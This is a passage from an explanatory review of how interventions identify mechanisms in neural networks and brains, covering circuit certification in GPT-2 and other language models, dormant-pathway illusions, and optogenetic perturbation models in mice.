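In an example from He and colleagues, recordings of any length miss information because two units are unrecorded. The network has five units, each on or off. At each step, a unit turns on if an odd number of the others were on, but it sometimes makes an error. A unit's fidelity ranges from 0, if its state doesn't depend on its inputs, to 1, if it never makes an error. The experimenter knows the starting state and records three of the units.

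To see what the recordings reveal, write "off" as +1 and "on" as −1. Each unit's next value is then the product of the other four units' values and an error term, which is −1 if the unit errs and +1 otherwise. The average of the error term is the unit's fidelity. Let r be the product of the three recorded values, and let h₁ and h₂ be the hidden ones. The next hidden values are

e₁ r h₂ and e₂ r h₁,

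where e₁ and e₂ are the error terms. Their product is e₁e₂h₁h₂, because r appears twice and cancels. The recorded units also respond only to the product h₁h₂, so the recordings depend on the hidden fidelities only through the average of e₁e₂, which is the product of the two fidelities. Hidden units with fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 therefore give exactly the same recordings as units with fidelities of 0.50 and 0.64, since both products are 0.32.

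An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by setting the first hidden unit to "off" after the first step. The product h₁h₂ then depends only on the second unit, whose fidelity is 0.80 in one network and 0.64 in the other. Dividing 0.32 by the second unit's fidelity gives the first unit's fidelity.

The difference is small, however. If every unit is off at the start and the recorded units have the reliabilities that He and colleagues chose, the three recorded units are all off at the next step in 26.4 per cent of trials for one network and 24.7 per cent for the other. The intervention makes it possible to tell the networks apart, but doing so from this reading alone would take at least about 1,300 trials on average, at an error rate of 5 per cent.

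Sometimes recording another unit is enough to tell two mechanisms apart. He and colleagues compare a recurrent network of four such units with a feedforward chain that has the same relationship between its input and its output two steps later, so setting the input and reading the output at that delay can never distinguish them. Recording one unit between the input and the output gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reaches those odds after about four trials.

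### Certifying which components are enough

He and colleagues apply the same theory to circuits in trained networks. They perform interchange interventions on sets of components, using a second input that requires a different answer. A set's success rate is how often intervening on it makes the network give the second input's answer. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold, usually 90 per cent.

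Researchers trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. All 30 reached perfect accuracy, but 10 had circuits of two units, 19 had circuits of three and one had a circuit of four. They tested every set of units on every combination of inputs in the test, so sampling error cannot explain the difference in circuit size.

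They also studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that other researchers had trained from different random seeds. They had the models predict the name of the person who receives something, the task on which Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models, and swapped the outputs of attention heads at the last word between sentences that required different names.

| Model | Task accuracy | Success rate of best two heads | Success rate of best three heads | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% | Interventions to certify the 90% claim (median) |
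|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

At the 90 per cent threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other five models need two. The random seed may not be the cause of this difference, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately from the others. The 95 per cent threshold gives clearer evidence that the seed has an effect, because some of the five models trained by the same recipe need two heads and others need three.

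Circuit size therefore depends partly on an arbitrary threshold, and so does the cost of certifying it. For a success rate slightly above a threshold τ, the information distance is approximately

D* ≈ Δ² / [2τ(1 − τ)],

where Δ is the gap between the two. Halving the gap quadruples the number of interventions. This is why certifying a pair that succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time took 391 interventions, while certifying a set of three that succeeds 90.5 per cent of the time took almost 94,000.

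Researchers usually test a circuit on a fixed batch of prompts and report whether its score passes a threshold. When He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the best circuit's true success rate, this method wrongly passed at least one circuit 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000. Their own method made no such error in 3,600 audits of six models.

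The researchers then studied seven larger language models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, in which they could not test every set of heads. They searched for promising sets and estimated their success rates in a pilot study. Before the main test, they registered each claim and the number of interventions they expected it to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number used fell within the predicted range 89 per cent of the time.

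This success rate does not mean that most claims about circuits are true, because he and his colleagues registered only claims that the pilot study had supported, and tested only those they expected to have the resources to test. Their result is better evidence that researchers can predict the resources needed to test a promising claim.

Each claim had the form "some set of at most k heads is enough". One successful set proves such a claim, but other sets may also be enough. In the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, for example, 85 different circuits are each enough. A certificate can therefore be sound while leaving open which of several sets to use in an explanation.

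Showing that no smaller set is enough is harder, because the researchers must rule out every smaller set. For a single model, ruling out every individual head took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together established the exact circuit size. To recall the capitals of countries, for instance, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Qwen2.5 language model needed exactly two heads, while a smaller version and a larger one each needed exactly three. Knowing the exact size still doesn't show that only one set of that size works.

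### Interventions that activate dormant pathways

Interventions are informative because they can put a network in a state it never enters by itself. But its behaviour in that state may depend on parts it doesn't normally use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that returns its input, x. Its three hidden units have activations x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output.

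Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if the input were 5. Replacing the third activation with 5 gives activations of 1, 0 and 5, and the output is 5. The researcher could instead raise the sum of the first two activations from 1 to 5 while keeping their difference at 1. The activations become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. However, this second intervention works by activating the second unit, whose activation is 0 on every real input.

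Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on the same task of predicting a name. They used training to find a direction in one layer's hidden units that controlled the choice of name. Replacing the activity along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 per cent on average. Yet replacing the activity of all the hidden units in that layer slightly strengthened the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. They concluded that the intervention had activated a dormant pathway.

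*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the last of these tests also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit example, the third unit's direction has a part that cannot affect the output. Removing that part leaves only 20 per cent of the effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5, and the test would count the third unit as an illusion too. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also note that the GPT-2 intervention changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference still matters, because several components often contribute to the same choice.

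The first objection is a good reason not to rely on that test alone, but it does not explain why replacing the whole layer's activity had no such effect. The experiment supports the claim that the direction can influence GPT-2's choice of name, but the result for the whole layer counts against the claim that GPT-2 normally uses this direction to choose.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, likewise argue that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim being made. They found that three common kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. Even swapping one natural value for another can do this. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside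 the disc. An unnatural state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

When an intervention succeeds, researchers usually cannot tell whether it worked through the model's normal mechanism or a different one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they could identify some of these cases. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts unless an intervention activated them, so any intervention that depended on them to succeed had worked through the wrong mechanism. The distance between an altered activation and natural ones was a poor predictor of whether the intervention had depended on a planted pathway. Interventions optimised to produce the desired answer were especially likely to use these pathways.

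Liu and Chen had more success with a test that restricts each unit in the later layers to the range of values it takes on natural inputs, then measures how much of the intervention's effect remains. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions seemed to depend on values outside this range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on one task when the search for interventions could not use the direction that normally carries the information. The true rates could be higher, because the test often misses pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

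The same doubt applies to the circuits that He and colleagues certified. Each replaced head's output comes from a real input, but that output may never occur alongside the other heads' outputs. The certificate guarantees how often the replacement succeeds, but it doesn't show whether the model normally relies on those heads.

### Predicting the effect of perturbations in mice

Interventions in living tissue are much less precise. Extreme temperatures, which expose differences between crustacean circuits, act on many neurons at once, as does the suppressive input that Das and Fiete propose. Optogenetics, which makes chosen types of cell respond to light, is more selective. Experimenters often silence an area of the cortex by using light to activate its inhibitory neurons.

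Sourmpis and colleagues used such experiments to test models fitted to ordinary recordings, comparing a generic recurrent network with a biologically constrained one. In the constrained model, neurons produce spikes, each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all (Dale's law), and inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area. A penalty also favours sparse connections between areas.

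They first fitted both kinds of model to two simulated circuits of 500 neurons, one feedforward and one recurrent, whose unperturbed activity was almost identical. They then tested the models on real recordings from six areas of the mouse cortex. The mice had learned to lick for water after a touch on a whisker. They did not fit either kind of model to perturbed trials.

| Test | Generic model | Biologically constrained model |
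|---|---|---|
| Simulated circuits, mismatch with normal activity | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| Simulated circuits, error in the predicted effect of perturbation | 48.5 percentage points | 7 percentage points |
| Mouse recordings, mismatch with normal activity | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Mouse recordings, error in the predicted effect of perturbation | 21 percentage points | 16 percentage points |

In the simulated circuits, the effect of perturbation is the change in how often area A responds, and in the real ones it is the change in how often the mouse licks. In both cases, the model that fitted normal activity better was worse at predicting the effects of perturbation, so choosing a model by its fit to ordinary recordings would have selected the wrong one.

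Dale's law and local inhibition explained most of the improvement. A model without these constraints can give an inhibitory neuron a direct connection to another area, or make it excite its targets. Other connections may largely compensate for such a mistake, but it becomes obvious when light activates all the inhibitory neurons in an area. Spikes and sparse connections made little consistent difference.

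The advantage in mice was modest, and the average error of 16 percentage points is large enough that other mechanisms remain plausible. Sourmpis and colleagues also chose the strength of the simulated light to match the mice's licking as well as possible, so the perturbation data influenced the test. The experiments silenced whole brain areas and recorded only behaviour during the perturbations, so two models could predict the same change in licking through different mechanisms.

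More precise interventions would separate more of these models, but each one takes time. Sourmpis and colleagues estimate that measuring the effect of stimulating one small group of neurons in one short time window would take dozens of trials. They suggest using a fitted model to choose the neurons instead. They increased or reduced a simulated mouse's jaw movement by stimulating a few dozen neurons chosen this way, but they have not tried it in an animal.

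Experimenters may not always need precise control over an intervention. *Identifying Neural Source Dynamics from Unknown Local Interventions* (Mussabayeva, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated EEG, in which sensors on the scalp record a mixture of signals from sources in the brain. If an experiment activates source 1 and activity never spreads from there to source 2, repeating the experiment will never reveal how source 2 affects the other sources. But if an intervention briefly lets source 1 activate source 2, subtracting the normal response leaves only the activity that started at source 2. The first pattern left at the sensors then identifies the source, even if the experimenter didn't know where the intervention acted or how strong it was.

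Mussabayeva and colleagues simulated 32 systems, each with 12 sources, of which ordinary trials reached only four. By adding eight interventions with unknown targets, they recovered the dynamics of all 12 sources in every system, while the methods they tried without these interventions failed every time. Their method assumes that the dynamics are linear, that each intervention changes the input to one source for a single time step, and that the anatomical model of how each source appears at the sensors is accurate.
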